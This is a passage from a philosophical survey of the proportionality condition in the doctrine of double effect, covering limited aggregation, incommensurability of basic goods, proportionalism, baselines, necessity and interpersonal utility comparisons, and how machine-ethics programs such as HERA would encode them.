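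Tomlin also considers two rules under which claims of equal strength are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Under both rules, adding a claim to a group can count against that group. He suspects that any rule for choosing the anchor will have at least one fault, because using several anchors treats equal claims unequally, while using only one lets an added claim count against its own group.

Defenders of limited aggregation had already answered an objection about adding a third group. Given a choice between preventing 10 severe impairments and 100 mild ones, limited aggregation favours preventing the 100. If saving one dying person becomes a further option, it favours preventing the 10. Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that it would be disrespectful to let someone die to prevent mild impairments, but not to prevent severe ones. Tomlin accepts this reply but argues that it does not help with his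 own cases, because turning the lifeboat away from a dying person does not show him respect.

A more promising reply is to compare claims in smaller groups. Tomlin points out that, in the case with the billion, the 10 severe impairments outweigh the death and the billion mild ones outweigh the one. In a doctoral thesis, van Gils (2019) develops sequential claims-matching, which applies relevance within smaller groups instead of using one anchor for the whole choice. It resembles the pairing rule for harms and goods, except that several weaker claims can together match a stronger one.

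### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton uses a dilemma in *Always Aggregate* (2018) to argue that limited aggregation has implausible results even if it escapes Tomlin's cases. Some versions let a losing group overtake a winning group even though the winning group gains more and stronger claims, much as in the case of the billion mild impairments. Other versions let two losing groups combine to defeat the two groups that beat them, taken together.

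With the same strengths, two acts can each pass while a plan that combines them fails. The first act kills one person and saves 10 others from severe impairment, so it passes by 1,010 to 1,000. The second severely impairs 10 people and saves 100 from mild impairment, so it passes by 2,000 to 1,010. If a program evaluates both acts as a single plan, the harms total 2,010 but the benefits total only 1,010, because the mild impairments no longer count beside a death.

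Matching claims in smaller groups helps only if the program matches them in the right order. If it first compares the death with the 10 people saved from severe impairment, the benefits outweigh the harms both there and among the remaining claims. But if it first cancels the 10 severe impairments caused against the 10 prevented, only the death and the mild impairments are left, and the plan fails.

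Hart rejects Horton's argument in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, as the title indicates. A defender can say that combining the acts changes the moral situation. When the acts are separate, nobody with a mild impairment is competing with a person who will die, but when they form one plan, the 100 people's claims help to justify a death, and each of those claims ought to give way to that of the person who will be killed. This answer is reasonable if the acts belong together, for instance because neither can happen without the other. If they are independent, the agent could perform them one after the other and cause the same harms and benefits, so the verdict would depend only on whether the modeller had entered one plan or two.

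## The view that proportionality is a judgement without a common scale

Voorhoeve's principle can be applied only after someone has decided how strong each claim is, for instance that a death counts for twice as much as paralysis. Some Catholic philosophers think such figures are usually meaningless. Grisez, Boyle and Finnis (1987), in *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, argue that basic human goods such as life and knowledge are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. If so, "more good than harm" has no definite meaning when the good and the harm are of different kinds, and the proportionality condition must require something else.

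This view has some historical support. Aquinas compared a defender's force only with the force he needed, and Gury asked whether any virtue obliged the agent to refrain from acting. Grisez (1983), in *Christian Moral Principles*, finds a similar approach in some twentieth-century manuals of moral theology. Vermeersch appeals to justice, charity and piety. Aertnys and Damen suggest asking which virtue the agent would violate if he willed the bad effect instead of merely accepting it, which can be answered without adding up the good and bad effects.

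Other manuals describe a weighing, as Kaczor points out. Grisez himself admits that the classical moralists implied a common measure when they asked for a proportionate reason, though they never explained how to apply one. So the claim that the condition was never a sum is probably too strong, but the manuals give no unit that a modeller could use to add up good and bad effects.

### Why basic goods have no common unit

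Grisez, Boyle and Finnis find the basic goods by asking why someone does something, and then why he wants that, until no further reason is needed. Someone may enter a contest to win money, but he wants the money for something else. They think that the answers always end in one of seven kinds of good:

- life, including health and safety
- knowledge and the experience of beauty
- excellence in work and play
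- friendship and peace with other people
- inner peace
- harmony between one's conscience and one's conduct
- harmony with God or another source of meaning beyond the human

Their argument for incommensurability is short:

1. A basic good is a reason for acting that needs no further reason.
2. Two goods have a common measure only if they are the same kind of thing or both reduce to something more fundamental.
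3. If they were the same kind of thing, they would not be two different basic goods.
4. If they reduced to something more fundamental, they would not be basic.
5. So basic goods of different kinds have no common measure.

They also claim that two particular options can be incommensurable even when both serve the same good. A holiday at the beach and one in the mountains may both offer rest, but each has some appeal that the other lacks.

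The lack of a common scale rules out an ordinal test as well as the net utility test. Grisez and colleagues deny that either life or knowledge is better than the other, so on their view an ordinal test could not rank life above knowledge. Grisez argues that rough estimates do not help either, because an estimate is a guess based on experience of measuring, and people cannot estimate what they would not know how to measure.

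Many followers of Aquinas disagree. *Ethics Without God?* counters the incommensurability thesis with the older view that human goods form a hierarchy, ordered to one another and to an ultimate end. Grisez accepts some rankings, such as health above money, but denies that any ranking of basic goods can settle a choice. In his example, a couple must decide whether to spend Thanksgiving morning at a leisurely family breakfast or at a special church service. Neither option is obviously better, which suits his thesis, but the thesis is much harder to believe when one good is a round of golf and the other is a child's life.

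Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, discusses a golfer who sees a child drowning in a water hazard. In Moschella's view, the golfer has a reason to continue playing and a reason to stop, and must stop because the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated, defeats the reason to continue. This judgement does not rely on ranking life above play.

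Moschella allows counting in the switch case if the bystander knows nothing about the six people, because saving five lives achieves everything that saving one would, and more. But if the one person is the bystander's young daughter, or the five are escaped murderers, counting lives is no longer enough to decide.

### Moral norms in place of weighing

On this theory, a reason is proportionate if accepting the harm violates no moral norm. The agent must already have satisfied the norm against intending harm to a basic good, so the proportionality condition covers all the other norms.

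Fairness matters most when some people benefit and others suffer. In one of Grisez's examples, a gardener protects a crop with a poison that might also kill the neighbour's children. The gardener is probably acting unfairly, because he would object if a neighbour took the same risk with his own children. A doctor likewise lacks a proportionate reason for giving patients a harsh treatment he would not approve for those he loves. Moschella applies the test to bombing a tiny, unimportant munitions factory in a crowded city. She asks whether the attackers would still bomb it if it stood beside a camp holding their own captured soldiers.

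Existing commitments can justify choosing one good over another. Moschella gives the example of a scholar who must choose between dining with friends and staying home to finish a paper. Neither friendship nor knowledge is the greater good, but the scholar's commitment to her profession can justify staying home, provided it has not become an obsession. Commitments to relatives can also justify some preference for them, so fairness does not require treating a daughter and a stranger identically.

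Moschella also reclassifies the footbridge case. She thinks the man's body stops the trolley and his death is only a side effect, like the death of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade. In her view, the push is wrong because it is unfair to force him to do this. Her version of the proportionality condition therefore explains why the switch and the footbridge differ, which a count of lives cannot do. She still has to explain why turning the switch is fair, since the man on the side track does not consent either.

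The kidney stones case shows a weakness in the fairness test. The patient would receive both the relief and the lethal dose, so the doctor is not favouring one person over another. The doctor would surely refuse the dose for himself, but presumably because he thinks death is far worse than the pain. The test therefore still relies on the comparison that the theory tried to remove, now as a fact about what the doctor wants. Grisez answers that emotion may determine what people don't want done to them, but the principle of fairness turns this into a duty. That answer avoids circularity, but a commander who would callously sacrifice his own soldiers could pass the test and bomb the city.

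The theory also leaves some traditional cases open. Grisez permits the operation on the cancerous womb if both the woman and the fetus would otherwise probably die. If the fetus might survive without the operation, he is not sure that saving the woman would be impartial.

### Cataldo's five dimensions

Cataldo (2022), in *The Principle of the Double Effect as Preserving Integral Goodness*, reports five standards that the Catholic manuals generally used to decide how serious a reason must be. He lists them in a note without working through cases, so the examples below are only illustrations.

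| Dimension | A more serious reason is needed when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Badness of the effect | The harm is worse | A bystander will die rather than break a leg |
| Dependence on the act | The harm would not happen without the act | The fetus would survive if the surgeon did not operate |
| Proximity to the act | The harm follows more directly | A bomb kills a passer-by, rather than closing a road that an ambulance later needs |
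| Certainty | The harm is more likely | A drug always damages the liver, rather than rarely |
| Duty to prevent it | The agent has a stronger duty to prevent the harm | The person who lets a swimmer drown is the lifeguard |

Cataldo's five factors describe the harm and do not measure the good. They show when the reason for acting must be more serious, but not when it is serious enough. Cataldo gives no weights for combining them, so they do not settle whether an injury that is certain to happen needs a more serious reason than a remote risk of death. The duty to prevent harm is not an effect, so a program given only a list of effects would miss it.

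A modeller could convert each dimension into a score and multiply the scores, but the choice of scores would determine the verdict. Some comparisons are still possible without scores. If two acts aim at the same good, the one whose harm is worse on every dimension needs a more serious reason.

### The dispute over proportionalism

Other Catholic theologians wanted to give proportionality a much larger role. Cavanaugh (1995) traces their movement, proportionalism, to an article that Peter Knauer first published in French in 1965. In the English version, *The Hermeneutic Function of the Principle of Double Effect*, Knauer (1967) claimed that double effect was the fundamental principle of all morality. He argued that choosing one value always means giving up another, so every act has a bad effect that needs a justification.

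As Kaczor explains, Knauer then reduced the four conditions to one, proportionality. He dropped the condition that the act not be wrong in itself, because nobody needs to ask whether an act is permissible after deciding that it is wrong. The conditions on intention and means both forbid intending the harm. For Knauer, someone with a proportionate reason satisfies both, because he does not intend the harm in the moral sense, even if he uses it as a means. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life psychologically intends the loss of the leg, but morally he intends only to remove a threat to health.

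A programmer who followed Knauer could delete the means clause. If the remaining clause were a net utility test, the program would then permit the push from the footbridge. Knauer instead called an act disproportionate if it undermines, in the long run, the value it seeks, as when a student works so hard without food or rest that he learns less. He criticised weighing values because it assumes that goods are commensurable, though he also wrote of exchanging the smallest possible evil for the greatest possible gain. According to Kaczor, however, most proportionalists understood the condition as a duty to maximise value or minimise harm.

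The American Jesuit Richard McCormick defended proportionalism partly by pointing to the traditional doctrine. He asked what the fourth condition was supposed to do if nobody can compare different goods. He also argued that anyone who permits killing in self-defence or war, despite the commandment against killing, has to make the same comparison. Critics persuaded him to change his account of proportionate reason, and *Richard McCormick and Proportionate Reason* (Levy 1985) examines the revised version. According to Grisez, McCormick came to restrict the method to cases where the good and the harm belong to one category of value and come from the same act.

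The critics mainly objected that proportionalism is a kind of consequentialism, because it would let a good enough result justify any kind of act. John Paul II (1993) sided with them in *Veritatis Splendor*, a papal encyclical, which is an official letter on the Church's teaching. It rejects both proportionalism and consequentialism and holds that some kinds of act are always wrong, whatever the agent's further aims. Finnis (2015), in an article also titled *Veritatis Splendor*, calls the exceptionless norms against such acts the encyclical's central teaching. These norms protect double effect's conditions on the act and on the means, but they do not determine how much harm an agent may accept as a side effect of an act that is not wrong in itself.

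Grisez makes the more ambitious argument that proportionalism is incoherent. A moral judgement matters only if the agent could choose the wrong option. But if the agent knew that one option was definitely better overall, he would have no reason to choose another, so he would have no choice to make. Grisez concludes that proportionalism can only forbid choices that nobody could make.

Grisez's argument seems to fail. A factory owner may know that dumping poison in a river does more harm than good overall, and still dump it for the profit. Not dumping it is better overall, but it does not give him that profit. The argument works only when the better option offers everything the worse one offers.

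### Choosing without a common measure

McCormick also objects that people do choose between supposedly incommensurable goods. Those who go to war for their freedom are willing to sacrifice lives for it, so they must somehow have compared the two. Grisez replies that they made freedom the greater good for themselves by choosing it. On his view, a moral method should identify the right option before the choice, so a ranking that comes from the choice only rationalises it.

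The legal philosopher Joseph Raz explained how such a choice can still be reasonable. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he counts two options as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual sign is that slightly improving one option does not make it better than the other. Suppose someone is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the careers were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would make law the better choice. If it doesn't, the careers were not equal. On Raz's view, she has good reasons for either career and may simply choose, so her choice does not reveal a hidden ranking. In *Law-making and Incommensurability*, Mather likewise argues that lawmakers can still make many rational choices when their aims are incommensurable.

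The philosopher Ruth Chang agrees about the small improvement but thinks the options are still comparable. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and making one of them slightly more creative would not settle the question. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could run from the bad one to Michelangelo, and it would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, and she calls their relation parity. Two things on a par are not equal, but neither is better than the other. Other philosophers think such cases are merely vague, and they distrust arguments that rely on long chains of small steps.

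Grisez, Boyle and Finnis may have shown that life and knowledge have no common unit, but if Chang is right, people can compare things without one. This is a problem for the second step of the argument for incommensurability. A modeller could then accept that a death is far worse than a spoiled game while refusing to put a number on either.

Parity also makes the wording of the proportionality condition more important. Wordings that differ on an exact tie would also differ on an attack whose military gain is on a par with 30 civilian deaths. Sparing one civilian would break a tie but might not break parity, so the wordings could differ over a wide range of cases.

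### A program that can return "undetermined"

A programmer who accepts this view can still automate part of the judgement. After checking the means condition and necessity, the program could work as follows:

1. If the good and the harm are both lives, and it knows nothing relevant about the people, it compares the numbers.
2. It swaps the people who benefit with those who are harmed, and checks whether the agent's policy still gives the same verdict. If not, and no legitimate commitment explains the difference, it reports unfairness.
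3. It checks the act against a list of the agent's existing duties.
4. It looks for settled cases that decide the new one.
5. If none of these steps gives a verdict, it lists the reasons on each side, returns "undetermined" and refers the case to a person.

Cataldo's dimensions are useful for the fourth step. A past decision to permit an act also covers a new act that achieves at least the same good and is no worse on any dimension. A past prohibition covers a new act that achieves no more good and is at least as bad on every dimension.

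Suppose reviewers have permitted an attack on one kind of military objective when it would kill five civilians, and forbidden one that would kill 200. If nothing else differs, the program can permit an attack that would kill three and forbid one that would kill 300. It can't derive a verdict on an attack that would kill 30 from these two rulings. It also can't derive one on an attack that is certain to kill three, if the five deaths in the earlier case were only likely.

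Each new decision narrows the gap. If the reviewers permit the attack that kills 30, only attacks that would kill between 31 and 199 remain undetermined. The program can also detect some mistakes, such as forbidding an attack that would kill 20 after permitting one that would kill 30 for the same objective. But Grisez's objection to McCormick also applies here, because the reviewers' choices create the scale. If they were too willing to accept civilian deaths in the first cases, the program will repeat their error.

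"Undetermined" can also cover different situations. The program may lack a fact that a person might be able to find out, such as whether a building is occupied. But if the good and the harm are on a par, a person has no better scale for comparing them than the program does. Referring the case then has some value, because a person can be held responsible for the decision, but it does not make the decision more likely to be correct.

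The greatest drawback is that the program gives no verdict in many of the cases where people most want help. It decides the switch case, which few people find difficult as a question of proportion, but leaves Connell's bombing to a commander who may be no surer than Connell was. Leaving the decision to the commander is still better than giving a precise answer based on an arbitrary number, provided the commander has time to think.

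In an emergency, the person to whom the program refers a case may not have time to decide it. In the drone dilemma of Bonnemains and colleagues, the missile is already in the air. If the drone continues on its course while it waits for an answer, the missile will harm the civilians. If the drone is set to protect people whenever the verdict is undetermined, it will sacrifice itself and leave the factory under threat. Someone has to choose the default before the mission, and that choice determines the outcome in an emergency.

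## Which effects are compared, and with what alternative

Before a program can add up effects, rank them or refer them to a person, someone must decide which effects belong to the act. That decision requires a baseline, the situation against which gains and losses are measured. A patient who loses an infected leg is worse off than he was last month, but better off than if the infection had killed him. Existing programs use different baselines, and simple cases show that the choice can reverse a verdict.

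### People the act does not affect

In the planning model of Lindner and colleagues, a plan is proportionate if the utilities of all the facts that hold at the end add up to more than zero. Their trolley example assigns +1 to each survivor and −1 to each death. The following case is not theirs but uses the same utilities. An act saves one person and kills five others as a side effect, while ten people elsewhere carry on as before. The total is 1 − 5 + 10 = 6, so the act passes. Without the ten, the total would be −4 and the act would fail. Unrelated deaths can also change the verdict. In the trolley example, ten of them would lower the total for turning the switch from 4 to −6, so the program would forbid the rescue.

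Leaving out anyone the act does not affect, as a defender of the model might suggest, works only if no other plan affects them, because the program uses a single list of facts to judge every plan. Lindner and colleagues leave such people out of their own examples, which include only the people the trolley threatens. But suppose the agent could also save the one person by flooding a valley where the ten live. The modeller must then record whether the ten survive, and their +10 goes back into the total for the original plan.

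A more reliable repair is to subtract the total for a baseline:

| Act | Total at the end | Change from before the act | Change from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing five to save one, with ten unaffected | 6 | −10 | −8 |
| Turning the switch | 4 | −2 | 8 |

The situation before the act is a poor baseline. Everyone is alive until the trolley arrives, so even turning the switch looks like a loss. Doing nothing is a better one, because it gives the right sign in both cases and the ten unaffected people cancel out. (The changes are multiples of two because each death replaces a +1 with a −1.)

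"Doing nothing" has to mean that the agent does nothing, rather than whatever he would have done instead. Otherwise, a commander who planned to shell a whole town but shelled only one street would get credit for sparing the rest of the town.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

The HERA library, written by Lindner and colleagues, excludes from the sum any consequence that would have happened without the act. To apply this but-for rule, it switches the act off in the model, keeps the agent's other choices the same, and recalculates the consequences.

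Three equations describe the overloaded boat, where a1 is throwing the biggest man into the sea:

- c1 := ¬a1, so the boat sinks if the crew does not throw him.
- c2 := a1 ∨ c1, so he dies if the crew throws him or the boat sinks. (The sign ∨ means "or".)
- c3 := c1, so the other three die if the boat sinks.

When the program switches a1 off, the boat sinks and he still dies, so only the survival of the other three counts, for a total of 3.

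This is a reasonable measure of what the man loses, since he had only minutes to live, but the result depends on how the modeller describes his death. For example, a doctor may give a dying patient morphine that hastens death. If the model contains the fact "the patient dies this month", the death does not count against the doctor, because the disease would have killed the patient within the month anyway. If the fact is "the patient dies today", the death does count. If the modeller leaves out the date, no killing ever counts, because everyone dies eventually.

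The but-for rule also fails when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose two factories each release enough poison to kill the same villager. If the program switches off either factory, the other still kills him, so under the rule his death is a consequence of neither. Each factory then passes the proportionality clause because only its products are counted. Lindner and colleagues mention that the computer scientist Joseph Halpern has more elaborate definitions of causation for difficult cases, but they use the simpler but-for rule.

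A further problem appears if the crew of the boat could save all four people by throwing the cargo overboard instead. The program still compares throwing the man overboard with throwing nothing. In that comparison the boat sinks and the man drowns anyway, so the program doesn't count his death and the total is still 3. No other clause of double effect forbids the act, so the program permits the crew to drown him and keep the cargo.

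### How far ahead to look

In the example of Ann's headache pill, the verdict under Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's sum depended on the time horizon. The verdict can also depend on the length of a moment. Suppose an act starts a good worth 1 and a harm worth 0.5 at every moment, and the threshold γ is 10. The act passes only if the program counts at least 21 moments. That is 21 days if each moment is a day, but only 21 hours if the modeller switches to hours without rescaling the utilities.

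Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that increasing the horizon produces stronger versions of the doctrine. That is plausible for the means condition, since a longer horizon includes more harms that might be means. It is not generally true of proportionality, because in this example the longer horizon permits an act that the shorter one forbids.

A longer horizon can also make a passing action fail if the harm comes late. Suppose a builder insulates a school with asbestos, and the utility is 1 in each of the first 20 years and −2 in each later year, as people fall ill. With γ still at 10, using asbestos passes with a horizon of 24 years, when the total is 12, and fails with a horizon of 25, when the total is 10.

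Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow an infinite horizon, which may seem the least arbitrary choice because it counts the whole future. With an infinite horizon, any permanent surplus, however small, eventually exceeds any threshold. A permanent benefit of 0.01 per moment would outweigh a year of agony, however severe. The modeller could avoid this by making utilities shrink with time, which the formula allows, but would then have to choose how fast they shrink.

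### A less harmful way to the same good

None of these three calculations compares the act with alternatives that would achieve the same good with less harm. Aquinas's limit on a defender's force depends on that comparison, as does the version of double effect that the political philosopher Michael Walzer developed for war, which Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, describes as central to Walzer's book *Just and Unjust Wars*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer holds that people who foresee harming others as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. On this view, a pilot who doesn't want civilians to die must also accept the risk of flying lower if that would spare them.

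The encyclopedia also cites rules of customary humanitarian law from the International Committee of the Red Cross. The rules require attackers to take all feasible precautions to minimise civilian harm, and to give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. The entry points out that philosophers who use the bomber example never mention a duty to warn.

Among the programs that add up utilities for double effect, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's clause that the act be unavoidable comes closest to such a requirement. To justify it, they cite *Is the Principle of Double Effect Morally Acceptable?* (Khatchadourian 1988), which proposed that the agent should have no other practicable means to the same good with less evil consequences. Their own wording instead requires that the agent would rather the situation were different and that it did not have to act.

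Govindarajulu and Bringsjord left this clause out of their first program but formalised it soon afterwards in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), where they divide it into a desire and a belief. The agent must want to be in a situation where it has a permitted act with no bad effects, and it must believe that it would not perform the act it is now considering there. Their theorem prover derived the desire in about 0.8 seconds and the belief in about 8.4 seconds.

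These formulas describe the agent's regret and do not compare the agent's options. Suppose the bystander at the switch has a brake that would save all six people but bruise a passenger. He turns the switch instead and kills the man on the side track, while sincerely wishing for a harmless option and believing he would have taken it. He satisfies both formulas, although he has killed someone to avoid a bruise. Khatchadourian's condition would forbid his choice. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present their formulas as a first attempt and expect to refine them.

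A clause closer to Khatchadourian's would say that a plan is necessary if no other available plan both:

1. achieves the same good, and
2. does less harm.

This clause doesn't require weighing a factory against a life, or pain relief against death, because both plans produce the same good. It also doesn't require a baseline, because people whom neither plan affects appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out.

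The program must still compare harms with other harms. It could do this with only a ranking of harms by seriousness, using the pairing rule that earlier matched harms with goods. One plan then does less harm than another if each of its harms can be paired with a different harm of the other plan that is at least as serious, and the other plan also has an unpaired harm or a more serious harm in some pair. The bruise from braking is less serious than the death from turning the switch, with which it is paired, so the clause forbids turning the switch.

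If braking would bruise five passengers, however, four of the bruises cannot be paired with another harm, as in the case of the drowning child. The bystander is then permitted to kill the man, unless the modeller also ranks five bruises as less bad than one death. So a necessity condition often requires an exchange rate between different harms, even though it does not require one between goods and harms.

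### Why necessity is harder to check

Checking a necessity clause, like checking the utilitarian principle, requires a search through alternative plans. The Freiburg principle against avoidable harm, which Lindner and colleagues name after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, requires a similar search. For each harm, the program looks for a plan that prevents it.

That search ignores the good the original plan was meant to achieve. Turning the switch therefore fails because doing nothing would have spared the man on the side track, and doing nothing fails because turning the switch would have spared the five, so neither plan is permissible. A necessity clause avoids this by counting only alternatives that would reach the same goal.

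Adding the goal does not make the search easier in the worst case. Any planning puzzle, such as getting a robot through a warehouse of locked doors to deliver a medicine, can be turned into a necessity check by adding a shortcut that delivers the medicine but injures someone. The shortcut is necessary only if the original puzzle has no harmless solution, so a program that could always check necessity could also determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. Checking necessity is therefore as hard in general as planning, which puts it in the same complexity class as the utilitarian check.

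A modeller can reduce the computation by giving the program a short list of options, as in HERA. Comparing an act with nine alternatives takes almost no time, but if the modeller forgets to list the brake, the program will classify turning the switch as necessary. The program could instead search for a fixed time, but this would show only that it did not find a less harmful plan. That may be acceptable, since people's searches are also limited. Khatchadourian requires an act to be necessary only on the best evidence available to the agent.

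### What necessity leaves open

Even an exhaustive search for alternatives depends on how the modeller describes the goal. Khatchadourian discusses a bomber who will kill ten thousand civilians by destroying a munitions factory. If the goal is to destroy the factory and only bombing can do it, the bombing is necessary. But he adds that the bomber should leave the factory alone if some equally effective way of weakening the enemy would kill fewer civilians. The goal is then to weaken the enemy, which makes far more alternatives relevant. A modeller could also make almost any plan necessary by describing the goal narrowly, for example as destroying this factory tonight.

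An alternative may also achieve slightly less good. Suppose braking would save only four of the five people on the main track, while turning the switch would save all five but kill the man on the side track. Five of the six survive either way. Because braking does not achieve the same good, it does not count as an alternative under the necessity clause, which therefore permits turning the switch. Walzer's demand that agents give up some benefit to reduce harm would probably favour braking.

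Khatchadourian goes further than Walzer here. When two acts each do some good and some harm, he prefers the less harmful act even if the other has a better balance of good over harm. He sets no limit on how much good the agent must give up. Taken literally, his rule would favour an act that cures one headache and causes a pinprick over an act that saves a city and causes a bruise. A sensible limit would specify how much good an agent must give up to avoid a given harm, which is the exchange rate the necessity clause was supposed to make unnecessary.

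Risk to the agent raises a similar difficulty. Suppose bombing from high altitude will kill ten civilians, while bombing from low altitude will kill two civilians and both crew members. If the clause counts every death equally, four deaths are fewer than ten, so the crew must fly low and die. Walzer accepts a limit to the risks soldiers must take. If the clause treats low flight as unavailable whenever it endangers the crew, they may bomb from a safe height however many civilians that kills.

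The dominant view in the just war tradition, according to McMahan, lies between these extremes. Soldiers must accept a greater risk to themselves than they would otherwise impose on civilians, but only up to a point. A soldier might have to accept a 3% chance of dying to spare a civilian a 2% chance, which increases the total risk, so minimising harm cannot explain the requirement. Writers in the tradition disagree about where the limit lies, and McMahan notes that nobody in combat knows the relevant probabilities even approximately. A program that applied this view would need a figure for how much a soldier's risk counts against a civilian's, which a search for less harmful plans cannot provide.

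## What each test assumes about comparing people

Weighing a soldier's risk against a civilian's requires comparing what different people stand to lose, and any sum in which one person's gain offsets another's loss requires a similar comparison. If an act lowers Ann's welfare by 3 and raises Ben's by 4, the sum is 1 and the act passes the net utility test. If the modeller had measured Ann's welfare in units half as large, her loss would be 6, the sum would be −2 and the act would fail, although its effects on Ann and Ben would be the same.

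Double effect programs do not fix these units. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's utility function has no separate input for the person affected. Dennis (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describes double effect in Juno, a re-implementation of HERA, where the utility function is also simply part of the model.

The units do not matter when the good and the harm fall on the same person. The kidney stones patient gets both the relief and the lethal dose, so doubling his scale doubles both numbers and does not change the sign of the total. The units can matter when one person is harmed for another's benefit, as in the switch case.

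### Whether anyone can make the comparison

The classic doubt about comparing people's satisfaction comes from the economist Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*. He attacked a popular argument for redistribution, which held that an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins accepted that the more of a thing people have, the less they value an extra unit of it, but he denied that this allows anyone to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

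Robbins argues that if two observers disagree about which of two goods A prefers, they can ask A or watch what he chooses. Neither method would settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each claim to be more satisfied, neither can look into the other's mind, and a blood test would not measure satisfaction. Robbins imagines someone from another civilisation who claims that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as an inferior caste does. He writes that one might call the claim hateful but could not refute it.

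He did not conclude that people should stop making such comparisons. He thought that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction was a convention, which someone can defend as convenient or as a moral standard but not as a scientific finding. This limits the damage his doubt does to a proportionality test. The test's result is a moral judgement anyway, so the test may rest on a moral assumption, provided the modeller admits to making one.

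The economist John Harsanyi thought that Robbins and others had exaggerated the difficulty. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with someone who cannot use a ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He then proposes that what a person gets from a situation depends on the situation and on that person's psychology:

u_i(A) = V(A, R_i)

Here A is the situation, R_i lists the characteristics that person i owes to genes, education and experience, and V represents psychological laws that are the same for everyone. Nobody knows V exactly, so people rely on rough estimates and will sometimes be wrong, especially about those from a very different background. Their judgements are still meaningful when they are mistaken. Harsanyi accepts that some cases are hard, such as whether admirers of esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim,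 but he thinks few moral decisions depend on such cases.

But V does not obviously fix the units. Suppose one psychologist uses V and another uses a function that doubles it for everyone with Ann's characteristics. Both predict the same choices from Ann, so her choices cannot show which is right. Harsanyi needs laws about satisfaction itself, and Robbins would reply that nobody can test those. Still, Robbins's standard of proof seems too strict, since it would also leave open whether other people feel pain at all. We can reasonably be confident that one person's broken leg is worse than another's mild headache, but much less so that Ann's loss is 3 when Ben's gain is 4.

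Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a common unit of utility in people's preferences alone. In their simplest case, each person's utility rises by t when they receive t more units of the same commodity, so a difference of 4 means the value of four more units for both Ann and Ben. The general theory replaces the commodity with any consistent way of changing a situation in measured steps. Caradonna and Raines do not claim that the resulting numbers measure what anyone feels. Several units may fit the same group of people and lead to different totals, and choosing between them requires further economic or normative considerations. If the unit is money, for instance, the modeller has to accept that a poor person's loss of a pound counts as much as a rich person's gain of one.

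### Changing the scale

A modeller can find out what a test assumes without first deciding whether people's gains and losses can be compared. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, points out that if a judgement must stay the same when certain information changes, that information is inadmissible. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, sets out how this works for scales of utility. If people's gains and losses are comparable, multiplying everyone's numbers by the same amount loses no information, but doubling only Ann's does. If they are not comparable, doubling hers loses no information either, so a verdict that changes when her numbers are rescaled has no real basis.

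Sen and Roberts are concerned with rules that rank whole states of society, but the method works equally well on a test for a single act. Three changes of scale are enough to separate the proportionality tests:

- **Common multiplier:** multiply the size of every effect by the same positive number.
- **Separate multiplier:** multiply only the effects on Ann.
- **Common stretch:** replace every size with another that keeps the order, such as its square. If Ann and Clare each lose 3 and Ben gains 5, the sum is −1. After squaring, it is 25 − 9 − 9 = 7.

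| Test | Common multiplier | Separate multiplier | Common stretch | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum above zero | No change | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Amounts are comparable across people |
| Sum above γ | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Amounts are comparable, in a unit fixed in advance |
| Ratio above k | No change | Can change the verdict | Can change the verdict | Amounts are comparable across people |
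| Ranking of effects across people | No change | Can change the verdict | No change | One person's harm ranks above or below another's good |
| One-to-one pairing | No change | Can change the verdict | No change | The same, for every harm and good that might be paired |
| Lexical order | No change | Can change the verdict within a level | Can change the verdict within a level | Effects on different people belong to the same levels, and amounts within a level are comparable |
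| Pareto | No change | No change | No change | Each effect is good or bad for the person it concerns |

The sum and the ratio make the same assumption about comparing people, but a ratio can allow for errors in those comparisons, just as it can for underestimated deaths. When Ann loses 3 and Ben gains 4, the total is negative if her true loss is more than a third larger than recorded. A modeller who thinks comparisons between people are only roughly accurate therefore has reason to require a ratio, even if he sees nothing special about causing harm.

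The first row of the table applies to sums of gains and losses. The Freiburg planning clause adds up the utilities of a final state, so it also needs a zero that means the same for everyone. Suppose Ann ends at 2 and Ben at −1, for a total of 1. If the modeller moves Ann's zero so that all her utilities fall by 2, the total becomes −1, though nobody's gains or losses have changed.

None of these tests depends on whether Ann started out worse off than Ben. That would require comparing levels, which Harsanyi distinguishes from comparing gains and losses. Voorhoeve's principle requires both kinds of comparison, because the strength of a person's claim depends partly on how badly off they would otherwise be.

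The ordinal tests use less information, but they still require comparisons between people. If Ann loses 3 and Ben gains 4, her loss ranks below his gain, but doubling her scale turns the loss into 6 and ranks it above. The model of Bonnemains and colleagues contains only rankings, so it has no numbers to rescale. But anyone who enters "Ann's broken leg is proportional to Ben's recovery" has made the kind of judgement that Robbins thought nobody could test. If the modeller defines "close to" as a fixed difference δ, as in Luce's simplest case, even multiplying everyone's numbers by the same factor can change the verdict.

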